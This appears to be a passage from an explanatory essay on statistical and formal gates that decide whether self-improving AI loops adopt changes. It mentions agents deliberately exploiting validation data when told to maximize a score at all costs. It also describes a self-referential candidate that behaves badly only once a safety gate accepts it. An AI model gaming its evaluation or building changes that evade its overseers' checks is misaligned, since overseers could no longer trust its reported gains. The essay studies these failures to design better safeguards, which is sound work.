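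If the margin is half a percentage point and the best score so far is 90.0%, the Ladder returns 90.0% for a submission that scores 90.3% and 91.0% for one that scores 90.8%. If the bank adopted a candidate only when the Ladder released a new score, a rule about reference numbers would have to correct at least eight of its ten payments to pass. It would pass about 5% of the time, compared with 38% under the greedy gate.

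The Ladder works because a score can't keep rising by half a point forever. It can do so at most 200 times between 0% and 100%, so a record of when the score rose, and to what, describes the whole history. That leaves far fewer possible histories than a new exact score every round. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the released score stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far. After k submissions on n test cases, the error is at most of the order of

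(log k / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by ten but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 26%.

The bound is still far too loose for the bank. Ignoring constant factors, it allows an error of about 17 percentage points for 100 submissions on 1,000 payments, and 1.7 points on a million payments. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. By the same reasoning, ten loops that share a test set and pool their answers would need ten times as many cases. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

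A margin also rules out some improvements. Most of the changes that autoresearch kept were probably small improvements, and a gate that required larger ones might have rejected them.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Heavily reused tests have stayed more reliable than the theory might suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final results in over a hundred contests on Kaggle, a competition website, and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

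There are exceptions. In a Kaggle contest on data about the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, much as a narrow loop does. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team led the public leaderboard but came eighth on the data held back for the final ranking. Bertran and colleagues also cite Schneider and colleagues (2025), who found that overfitting while tuning hyperparameters is common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings are worse than the defaults.

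Bertran and colleagues tested automated loops directly by giving AI agents eight machine-learning tasks and letting them see only their scores on hidden validation data, for up to several hundred rounds. Results on a separate dataset that the agents never used kept pace with the validation scores. Agents that were told only whether each model beat the previous best did about as well as those that saw full scores.

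Their explanation is that good strategies are short. A new agent could usually match the original's result from a description of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too short to include the quirks of thousands of test cases. This reassuring result did not hold when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. The validation result then beat the unseen one by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Deliberately exploiting a test is a separate problem from accidental overfitting, but access to the cases makes both easier.

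The size of the test set also matters a great deal:

| Experiment | Reused test cases | Overstatement at the end, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang, models rewriting their instructions | 16 | 13 to 20 |
| Hu and Tang | 256 | 1 to 5 |
| Sun and colleagues, a model tuning a classifier | 2,000 | 0.43 |
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 | 0.15 |

The experiments used different tasks and slightly different measures, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is clear enough. Sun and colleagues' result also shows that a loop can make real progress overall even when some of the changes it accepts don't help. Their greedy loop truly improved by about seven points over 200 rounds, although nearly a fifth of the changes it accepted with 2,000 cases were not improvements.

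Some of what looks like overfitting may only be noise. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced a decline in performance that others had seen in research agents during long searches. Those agents scored their own results, on data splits that could change between attempts. When the researchers kept the test set the same and stopped the agents from scoring themselves, the decline disappeared, and it made little difference whether they picked the final model using the reused cases or unseen ones. They warn that true overfitting could still appear as agents get more computing power.

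How much the fraud alarm's loop can overfit its test set depends largely on the edit surface. A loop that can only set a threshold in steps of 0.01 has 101 possible results, however many rounds it runs, so it can't memorize much about 1,000 payments. A loop that can add detection rules has no such limit. Because frauds are rare, the bank should also judge the size of its test set by the number of frauds rather than payments. The alarm may also lack some of the protection against overfitting that public benchmarks have. Bertran and colleagues cite work by Feldman and colleagues (2019) showing that a test with many possible answers is harder to overfit, and a fraud alarm has only two.

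The bank can measure the overstatement by setting aside cases that the loop never uses. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 test cases, scoring the first and latest versions on 64 set-aside cases removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about six points. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred cases. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) uses its final test only once, after the search has ended and the selected models are fixed. If the bank fed the result back to the proposer, the set-aside cases would become part of the reused test.

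## How can a gate limit its mistakes over many rounds?

A gate can ask for stronger evidence than a higher score. A common statistical standard is a 5% error rate, at which a useless candidate passes by luck no more than 5% of the time. That may be good enough for one candidate, but a loop tests many. If 40 useless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, and their luck is independent, the chance that the gate accepts at least one is

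1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A bank that tested one such candidate a night would reach this point in under six weeks, after adopting an average of two useless changes. To keep mistakes rare, the gate has to limit errors over the whole run.

### Error budgets

Suppose the bank will tolerate a 5% chance of making any false acceptance, however long the loop runs. This 5% is its error budget, and each test gets a share of it. If the bank plans exactly 40 tests, it can run each at an error rate of 0.125%. The chance of at least one false acceptance is never greater than the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays within 5% even if the tests' errors aren't independent.

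A loop with no planned end needs shares that shrink. One suitable schedule gives test number k an error rate of

0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

This comes to 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.012% for the twentieth. The shares never add up to more than 5%, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and nearly all the terms cancel in the sum. After k tests the loop has used k/(k + 1) of its budget, so the first test uses half.

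Suppose the bank's test uses 1,000 payments, half of them fraudulent, and the incumbent and the candidate disagree on 100. The greedy gate accepts a candidate that is right in 51 of the disagreements, while the schedule requires 61 at the first test and 69 at the twentieth. A candidate that is truly one percentage point worse than the incumbent passes the first test about 0.1% of the time under the schedule and 13.5% under the greedy gate.

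The error budget also makes the gate reject more good candidates. A candidate that is truly two points better wins 60 disagreements on average, so the greedy gate accepts it 97% of the time. With the error budget, the chance of accepting it falls to about 46% at the first test and 4% at the twentieth. This chance is called the power of the test, and the bank can raise it only by testing on more payments or allowing more errors.

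### Betting against "no improvement"

These calculations apply when the bank fixes the number of test payments in advance. The bank could use fewer payments by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the candidate is clearly ahead. But with an ordinary test this raises the error rate, because every extra look gives a useless candidate another chance to be ahead by luck.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that the gate may check at any time. The gate in *PACE* calculates it as the money it holds after a series of bets, starting with an imaginary €1. Each time the two versions disagree on a test case, the gate bets half its money that the candidate is right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches €20.

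If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair at best, so the money doesn't grow on average. A fair game can turn €1 into €20 at most one time in 20, since otherwise the average would rise above €1. By Ville's inequality, this limit holds however long the game lasts and whenever the player stops. To limit its error rate to α, the gate waits until the money reaches €1/α before accepting the candidate. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach €20, and each loss takes about 1.7 further wins to make up.

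The size of the bets affects which candidates can pass. A candidate that is two points better and disagrees with the incumbent on 10% of cases wins 60% of the disagreements. If the gate bets half its money each time, six wins and four losses turn €1 into 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about €0.71. The money tends to shrink even though the candidate is better, and the gate has less than an even chance of ever accepting it, no matter how many cases it tests. If the gate bet a fifth of its money each time, the same ten results would leave €1.22. The best size depends on how good the candidate is, which isn't known in advance, so some gates divide the money among several bet sizes.

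The experiments in *PACE* used small language models that solved school maths problems and rewrote their own instructions. Every round reused the same 40 test problems. In one experiment, the instructions contained a deliberately harmful line. The greedy gate accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false acceptances. PACE removed the harmful line and changed nothing else. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations, because it stopped each test as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

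In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly between attempts. The greedy gate made 13 to 21 changes per run, mostly useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE averaged less than one change per run. However, its caution can make it miss part of a moderate gain. When a milder harmful instruction lowered accuracy by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and the greedy gate recovered all 18.

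These results come from three to five runs per setting and cover only changes to prompts. PACE also guarantees its 5% error rate only for each candidate separately, so its theory does not rule out the two useless changes in 40 rounds.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines such tests with an error budget for the whole run. Its design, SGM, is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. SGM accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof.

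The main theorem concerns two events in each test k. Hₖ is the event that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and Aₖ is the event that the gate accepts it. The theorem assumes that, given everything that has happened before test k, a useless candidate passes with probability at most αₖ. It also assumes that all the αₖ together add up to no more than a budget δ. Then

P(Hₖ and Aₖ both happen for at least one k) ≤ δ

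The chance of a false acceptance in test k is at most αₖ for every possible history, so it is also at most αₖ on average over all histories. Adding these chances over all the tests shows that the chance of any false acceptance is at most δ. The proof doesn't need the tests to be independent, which matters because a proposer bases each new candidate on earlier results. If the score keeps its meaning throughout and the system changes only through the gate, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system's true performance never falls.

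The bank would have to fix the candidate, the scoring and the share of the budget before it draws the test cases. Rejected candidates also use up their share, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The loop must not be able to edit the gate. Wu and colleagues let the proposer screen candidates on separate development data first, and only the candidates that go on to the formal test use any of the budget.

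A gate that rejects everything also satisfies the theorem, so experiments have to show whether useful changes get through. Wu and colleagues used a small problem in which they could work out every candidate's true score. The system estimates integrals by dividing an interval into pieces, and the loop chooses among seven settings between 8 and 64 pieces. A setting's score is the share of 36 integrals that it gets right to within a given tolerance. Each gate went through 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, with these results at a tolerance of 0.001:

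| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight cases only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then SGM with a 5% budget for the run | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Formal testing clearly helped, but the error budget added no further benefit here. Testing each candidate at the 5% level avoided just as many mistakes with slightly fewer evaluations. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even screening alone produced no false acceptances. At that tolerance, all three gates that accepted changes reached the same final score, but SGM used about three times as many evaluations as screening.

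A second simulation generated a random mixture of helpful, useless and harmful candidates. False acceptances occurred in at most 0.2% of SGM's runs and in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs that applied a 5% test to each candidate. Both figures are far below 87%, partly because screening removed most useless candidates. Nearly all the mistakes that SGM avoided were changes with no effect, so avoiding them didn't raise the score.

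SGM's strictness also made it miss real improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10 on the simulation's scale, it accepted 0.32 helpful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the 5% test. By the tenth formal test, SGM had only a 4.6% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same error rate and at most 512 observations could raise that chance above 14.6%, so a better test could not have helped much. For a loop whose mistakes are mostly harmless, an error budget this strict seems to lose more in missed improvements than it gains by preventing mistakes.

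Wu and colleagues also ran SGM on a real learning task, recognizing photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. They trained a neural network at a learning rate of 0.1, then trained three copies of it further at different rates. The copy that did best on development images became the candidate. In the formal test, on 25,000 images drawn at random from a separate pool, only the candidate was right on 3,941 images and only the incumbent was right on 954. SGM accepted the candidate, which was 11.9 percentage points more accurate.

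The loop then trained three more copies from the new incumbent. The best of them was 0.43 points ahead on the development images, enough to pass a greedy gate. In the formal test it won 401 disagreements and lost 405, so SGM rejected it. On 12,804 further images, which the loop had never used, the rejected version was 0.04 points better than the incumbent, so the rejection made practically no difference.

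This run shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to show how often it makes mistakes. Both decisions were also easy, since lowering the learning rate late in training is a well-known way to improve a network, and a 5% test for each candidate would have led to the same choices. Wu and colleagues no longer treat several of their earlier results as proven improvements. In one of these, the average gain over 25 paired training runs was 2.35 points, but the lower bound on the true gain was a loss of almost 80 points.

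### The cost of certifying a two-point gain

Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many test cases are enough. If a candidate's true gain is μ and the gate should have a probability of at least 1 − β of accepting it, then for a test at error rate α it is enough that

n > (2/μ²) × (√log(1/α) + √log(1/β))²

For a gain of two percentage points, μ is 0.02, and for 80% power, β is 0.2. At the first test of the schedule, α is 0.025 and the formula gives about 51,000 cases. At the twentieth test, it gives about 91,000.

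The formula assumes only that the difference between the two scores on any case lies between −1 and 1. It therefore allows for versions that disagree on every case, which makes a small average gain hard to see. A candidate in a narrow loop usually makes the same decision as the incumbent most of the time. The paired sign test, which SGM used on the photographs, ignores the cases where both versions are right or both are wrong. It asks whether the candidate won more of the disagreements than a fair coin would. If the versions disagree on 10% of cases, a two-point gain means that the candidate wins 60% of the disagreements, and the test needs far fewer cases:

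| Test | Error rate | Cases by the general formula | Cases for the sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with no budget for the run | 5% | 45,000 | 1,500 |
| 1st in the schedule | 2.5% | 51,000 | 1,900 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 91,000 | 5,100 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 144,000 | 9,500 |

The required number of cases grows slowly from test to test. The thousandth test has an error rate 500,000 times smaller than the first, but it needs only about five times as many cases. Smaller gains also require more cases. Certifying a one-point gain, half the size, would take about 7,800 cases at the first test and 20,000 at the twentieth. The number also rises when the candidate disagrees with the incumbent more often. If the two versions disagreed on 20% of cases, the first test would need about 3,900 cases to certify a two-point gain.

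The total number of payments needed for testing matters more to the bank than the number needed for any single test. If every test used new cases, 20 tests would take about 82,000 payments. Half of them have to be frauds, and at 200 frauds a day, the bank would need nearly seven months to collect 41,000. If it knew in advance that it would run exactly 20 tests, splitting the budget equally among them would reduce the total to about 66,000. It could reduce the total further by screening candidates with a quick check and formally testing only one or two a month.

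The bank could also draw new random samples from a fixed pool of old payments. Wu and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds only for performance on that pool, so the loop could still overfit to it.

Wu and colleagues prove that a gate like SGM eventually stops accepting anything if the number of cases per test is capped and those cases can supply only a limited amount of evidence. The required evidence keeps rising until even a perfect result falls short. Their proof gives no useful estimate of when this happens, but the drop in power from 46% to 4% over the bank's first 20 tests suggests that the gate could become nearly useless long before then.

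### TRUST and the share of bad changes

SGM counts a single false acceptance as a failure, even if the loop has also made a hundred good changes. Gao and colleagues propose a gate called TRUST that limits the share of bad changes among those it accepts. It also ignores small losses. With a tolerance of ε, a change counts as bad only if its true effect Δ is −ε or worse. The quantity that TRUST controls is

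false evolution rate = average over possible runs of (bad changes accepted / all changes accepted)

A run that accepts nothing counts as zero. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues set the limit for this rate at 30% and the tolerance at ten percentage points.

TRUST uses e-values, but it bets against the claim that the candidate is at least ten points worse. The growth it requires depends on the remaining budget and on how many changes the gate has already accepted. By default, a run of 30 rounds uses a thirtieth of the 30% budget on the first test. This allows an error rate of 1%, so the gate accepts the candidate if €1 grows to €100. If the gate has accepted one change by the second test, the same share of the budget allows an error rate of 2%, and €50 is enough. After four acceptances, €20 is enough. The threshold falls because one bad change makes up a smaller share of a longer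 list of accepted changes.

A language model reads the proposed change and the history, then decides whether to use more or less of the budget than the default on the coming test. Poor decisions can waste the budget but can't break the guarantee, because the gate sets the error rate before it uses the test results. In the one setting where Gao and colleagues ran TRUST without the model, the final score fell from 44.91% to 43.78%, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

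The guarantee also assumes that the gate corrects enough for reusing test cases. TRUST draws its cases from the same 200 in every round, so the proposer can adapt to them. To allow for this, the gate requires somewhat better results on cases it has used before. The builders choose the size of this correction, β, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right value from data. In that same setting, 23% of accepted changes failed to improve the system when there was no correction, and none did when β was 0.03. If β is too small, the 30% limit may not hold.

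Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three sets of tasks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, DROP has questions that require arithmetic on a text, and APPS has programming problems. Two language models worked on each set, and the loop could change their instructions, memory and workflow. Each run lasted 30 rounds with up to 40 test cases per round, and 300 separate questions measured the results. The table gives the average gain over five runs, in percentage points:

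| Tasks and model | Greedy gate | PACE | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.87 | 10.15 | 11.58 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.66 | 26.42 | 27.72 |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.24 | 29.70 | 31.47 |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.15 | 13.22 | 17.22 |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.89 | 28.68 | 34.55 |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.03 | 26.24 | 26.53 |
| Average gain | 23.64 | 22.40 | 24.84 |
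| Accepted changes that didn't improve the system | 45.59% | 1.11% | 2.78% |

The last row uses a stricter standard than TRUST's own guarantee, since it counts as a mistake every accepted change that failed to raise the score on the separate questions. By that standard, TRUST made far fewer mistakes than the greedy gate. Its lead in final gain is much less certain, because the greedy gate did better in two of the six settings and the average lead of 1.2 points is only a little larger than its standard error (about 0.9 points if the runs are independent).

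The greedy gate could keep up because it also accepted more good changes. It accepted about half of the helpful candidates it tested, while TRUST accepted about 14%. But the greedy gate's scores were less stable. Their largest drop from an earlier level averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. A temporary drop might not matter to a research team that keeps only the final version, but for a bank that uses its alarm the whole time, TRUST's stability is probably a better reason to choose it than its small lead in the final score.

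The experiment also favoured cautious gates. Gao and colleagues deliberately gave the starting system weaknesses that were easy to repair, so a gate could gain 20 or 30 points from a few large improvements. In a system that is already well tuned, most of the remaining gains may be too small for TRUST to detect with 40 cases.

Gao and colleagues also ran two versions of SGM. Both had an error budget of 50%, but one accepted nothing and the other accepted only three changes across all its runs. The small number of test cases explains much of this. With 40 cases and the general bound, a candidate had to be 32 points ahead at the first test and 52 at the thirtieth. The sign test and e-values in Wu and colleagues' paper need much less evidence when the two versions being compared mostly agree, so the comparison doesn't show how well SGM would do with a more suitable test.

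### Bio-creep

TRUST's tolerance has a well-known danger, which drug researchers call bio-creep. They often run trials to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come close to the one before it, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software that changes after approval. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of the two and lowered neither by more than five points. Their policies differ mainly in which earlier version an update has to match:

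- Baseline compares each update only with the original version.
- Reset compares it only with the version now in use.
- BAC, short for bad approval count, compares it with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 periods to 0.2.
- BABR, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, makes the same comparisons but earns back some of its error budget whenever it finds a version that is clearly better than earlier ones.

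BAC also regains its budget over time, because a test stops counting once it leaves the window. Without this, the error rates would shrink towards zero and the policy would rarely approve anything. But this means the limit applies to each window separately, so bad approvals can still add up over many windows.

One simulation tried to cause bio-creep on purpose. Each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Every single update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the updates improved for 15 periods and then alternately got worse and better, ten periods at a time. The table shows the final sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs:

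| Policy | Steady decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset lost more than seven points in the steady-decline simulation, although every update it approved had passed a statistical test at 5%. Baseline prevented most of that loss. But in the other simulation, once the software had become much better than the original, Baseline kept approving updates that lost most of the improvement, because they still beat the original. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they compared each update with both old and recent versions.

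BAC and BABR were slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, all the policies ended with a sensitivity of about 80%, but sensitivity averaged 79.0% over the whole run for a policy that approved everything and 75.3% for BAC. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of this average performance. They leave more efficient automatic policies to future work, and suggest that human experts might do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy running between reviews. Their main simulations assume that the patients stay the same, which is unlikely over such periods.

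Like Reset, TRUST compares each candidate only with the current incumbent and permits a loss. With a tolerance of 0.10, a nine-point drop doesn't count as bad, even if it follows another nine-point drop. On the bank's test set, where half the payments are fraudulent, one such drop could take the alarm from catching 80% of frauds to 62%, with the same false alarms. A second would bring it down to 44%, and the false evolution rate would still be zero.

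Gao and colleagues' bound on the total loss allows for this. It includes any loss within the tolerance from each accepted change, and a smaller error budget doesn't reduce that part of the bound. Wu and colleagues make the same point about any gate with a tolerance, and refer to Feng and colleagues, who introduced comparisons with earlier approved versions.

No such decline appeared in the TRUST experiments, where the average fall was tiny. But those experiments used at most 40 cases per round, so a candidate had to look clearly better to pass. A larger test set would protect the bank against luck but make the tolerance more dangerous. Suppose a candidate is truly five points worse than the incumbent and disagrees with it on 10% of cases. With 1,000 fresh cases and an error rate of 1%, TRUST would usually accept the candidate, because there would be strong evidence that the loss is less than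 ten points.

TRUST's way of counting acceptances adds to the risk. Feng and colleagues avoided dividing by the number of approvals because a developer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions. In TRUST, harmless changes of this kind would lower the share of accepted changes that are bad and make later tests easier to pass.

The bank could reduce the danger by setting a much smaller tolerance, but small losses would still add up over a long run. It could also keep the best earlier version and require every candidate to come within the tolerance of both that version and the incumbent. If small losses accumulated, the gate would then soon reject a candidate, even if each loss was within the tolerance.

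## Can any gate be certain that a change is safe?

Every gate described so far can accept a bad change by chance, however unlikely the builders make it. A gate that accepted only changes backed by a mathematical proof would not have this problem.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program does its assigned task, while another, the proof searcher, generates candidate rewrites and searches for proofs that they are useful. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the builders supply as true. These describe the hardware, the initial code, what the builders know about the environment, and the utility function, which is the score the machine has to maximize.

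The proof must show that switching now has a higher expected utility than keeping the present code and searching further, not just that the candidate beats the present code. The gate therefore isn't greedy, because the comparison includes better candidates that further search might find. The machine may rewrite any of its software, even the utility function, but a new utility function must be better as measured by the old one. A fraud alarm built this way couldn't cut the cost of a false alarm from €5 to €1 just to raise its score, because the cut gains nothing when false alarms are still counted at €5.

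Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One obstacle is writing the axioms, because the bank could describe its computer exactly but not how fraudsters behave. Schmidhuber's design allows for uncertainty by letting the axioms list many possible environments, and the proofs then concern expected results. But if the bank's assumptions about fraud are wrong, the machine can still make a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof.

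The search is also extremely slow. The initial proof searcher tries every program that could write a proof, and each program's share of the running time shrinks exponentially with its length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets one step in 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 30,000 years to reach that step. The machine may speed up its own searcher, and Schmidhuber expects some of the proofs that justify this to be easy, but the slow searcher has to find them first.

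Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would miss some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and "this rewrite is useful" can be one of them.

Systems named after the Gödel machine have dropped its requirement for a proof. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) says that practical language-model systems replace intractable proofs with tests. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores. SGM uses statistical evidence with an error budget.

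### A candidate that defeats every gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate could accept every real improvement and nothing else. They allow candidates to be arbitrary programs and require only that the gate always halts with a yes or no. Their proof uses a simple score, in which a program gets 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

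1. Take an incumbent that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that contains the gate's code and uses it to work out whether the gate would accept this very candidate.
3. If the answer is yes, the candidate outputs 0. If the answer is no, it outputs 1.
4. Now run the real gate. If it accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and the gate has made a false acceptance. If it rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1 and the gate has missed a real improvement.

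The second step requires a program that can refer to its own complete code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the theory of computation, shows that such programs exist. In the bank's case, the candidate would be a fraud model that switches the alarm off if the gate accepts it and catches 90% of frauds if the gate rejects it.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. It also defeats a gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposer's candidates, even if the gate can read the proposer's code. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old and that the result for single candidates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. They have also written their main theorems for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

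Randomness doesn't help the gate. Suppose it flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time for every candidate. Because it always halts, it can use only a limited number of flips on any one candidate. If it uses ten, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and a program without randomness could run the gate on all of them and take the majority answer. That program would be a gate that is never wrong, which the proof has ruled out.

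Keeping the gate's code secret makes the harmful candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always halts, so it doesn't establish how often the person would be right.

Either half of the guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can avoid false acceptances by rejecting every change, or avoid missing improvements by accepting every change. A proof-based gate like Schmidhuber's is more useful than one that rejects everything. It makes no false acceptances as long as its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. So builders can be certain about the changes a gate accepts if they are willing to lose many good ones.

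### Time limits and falling quality

The guarantee is possible again if the gate tests a fixed number of candidates, each candidate has a fixed time to run, and the proposer has a limited time to produce each one. The gate can then run them all and pick one that scores higher than the incumbent within the time limit, if there is one. The trick from the proof fails because its candidate would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the time limit because the gate has to run all the candidates. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

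This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which that score rises every round while the true score falls. Suppose the bank's test contains ten frauds and counts an alarm only if it comes within a minute, although a later alarm would still save the money. The incumbent catches all ten, but always too late for the test. Each new version catches one more fraud in time and misses another completely:

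| Version | Caught in time (measured score) | Caught late | Missed | Caught in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that measured perfectly within its time limit would accept all five changes. None of the candidates uses information about the gate, and the result doesn't depend on chance, so an error budget wouldn't prevent the loss. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the missing frauds. They leave open how fast quality could fall if the proposer adapted to the timing of those longer tests.

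### What this means for a threshold

The impossibility proof hardly matters for a loop that can only move a threshold. A number such as 0.75 can't contain the gate's code or behave differently once the gate accepts it. With 101 possible settings, the bank can run every one on its stored payments and know exactly which did best on them. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes the similar point that, in model selection generally, the usual reasoning about validation data applies when the builders fix the family of candidates in advance and limit its complexity.

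The true score can fall even in this loop, because all that requires is a measurement that leaves something out. If a false alarm costs the bank €8 but the gate counts it as €5, the move from 0.80 to 0.75 looks like a gain but is a loss. With a fixed test, the measured score can rise at most 100 times before the loop runs out of settings, but the true score could fall each time.

A loop that writes code is closer to the situation the proof describes. But a time limit on each test still blocks the self-referring candidate, as long as the builders make no claims about what the code does outside the tests.

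### Sorting changes by fixed features

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a limit that doesn't depend on self-reference. It applies to a gate that classifies candidates as safe or unsafe using a fixed set of features, such as the average size of the model's parameters, rather than testing them thoroughly. Safe and unsafe candidates overlap on these features, so the gate can't separate them perfectly.

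Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe candidate in round n, and let TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the δₙ to add up to a finite total, so that risk stays limited over an endless run. The TPRₙ should add up to infinity, because otherwise the gate eventually stops accepting anything.

The two requirements conflict because overlap ties the rates together:

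TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

Here C is a constant that depends on the overlap, and β is less than 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n² and β is 0.6, TPRₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^1.2, so the sum of TPRₙ is finite. Scrivens proves that this sum is finite whenever δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1.

The bank's schedule from the previous section, 0.05/[k(k + 1)], is one of these. If the features separate safe from unsafe candidates by one standard deviation, the best possible gate would accept an average of only about 0.6 candidates in total over an endless run, even if every candidate were safe.

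Scrivens also calculates the most that such a gate can accept in a fixed number of rounds, N, if the δₙ add up to B. The best plan is to give every round an equal share of the risk. If the features follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the ceiling is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + 1)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a million rounds and B = 1, each round gets a risk of one in a million. Φ⁻¹ of that risk is −4.753, adding 1 gives −3.753, and Φ(−3.753) is 0.0000872. Multiplying by a million gives 87.2, which matches Scrivens's figure of about 87.

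That number is the expected number of acceptances if all million candidates are safe. If only half are, it falls to about 44. The accepted changes counted here are safe, but they aren't necessarily improvements. The ceiling also rises very slowly with the length of the run. A run of 100 rounds allows about 9 acceptances, and a run of a million rounds allows only about nine times as many.

Scrivens admits an exception to the result about endless runs. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite, but the best possible gate may be able to keep accepting safe changes forever. The ceiling for a fixed number of rounds still applies.

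The main theorem also assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe candidates stay fixed from round to round, and that the parameters vary continuously. An extension allows the distributions to change within limits. A threshold that moves in steps of 0.01 isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests 18 sorting gates on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Scrivens is the sole author of both this paper and the one it tests, so the experiments aren't an independent check. All 18 gates failed, but this supports the theorem less than it might seem, because most of them kept accepting unsafe changes at a roughly steady rate, so their total risk was bound to grow. One gate that Scrivens retrained every 50 steps rejected everything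 after step 42.

### Gathering more evidence

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the separation between safe and unsafe candidates is fixed. A gate that runs its candidates can increase that separation by using more cases.

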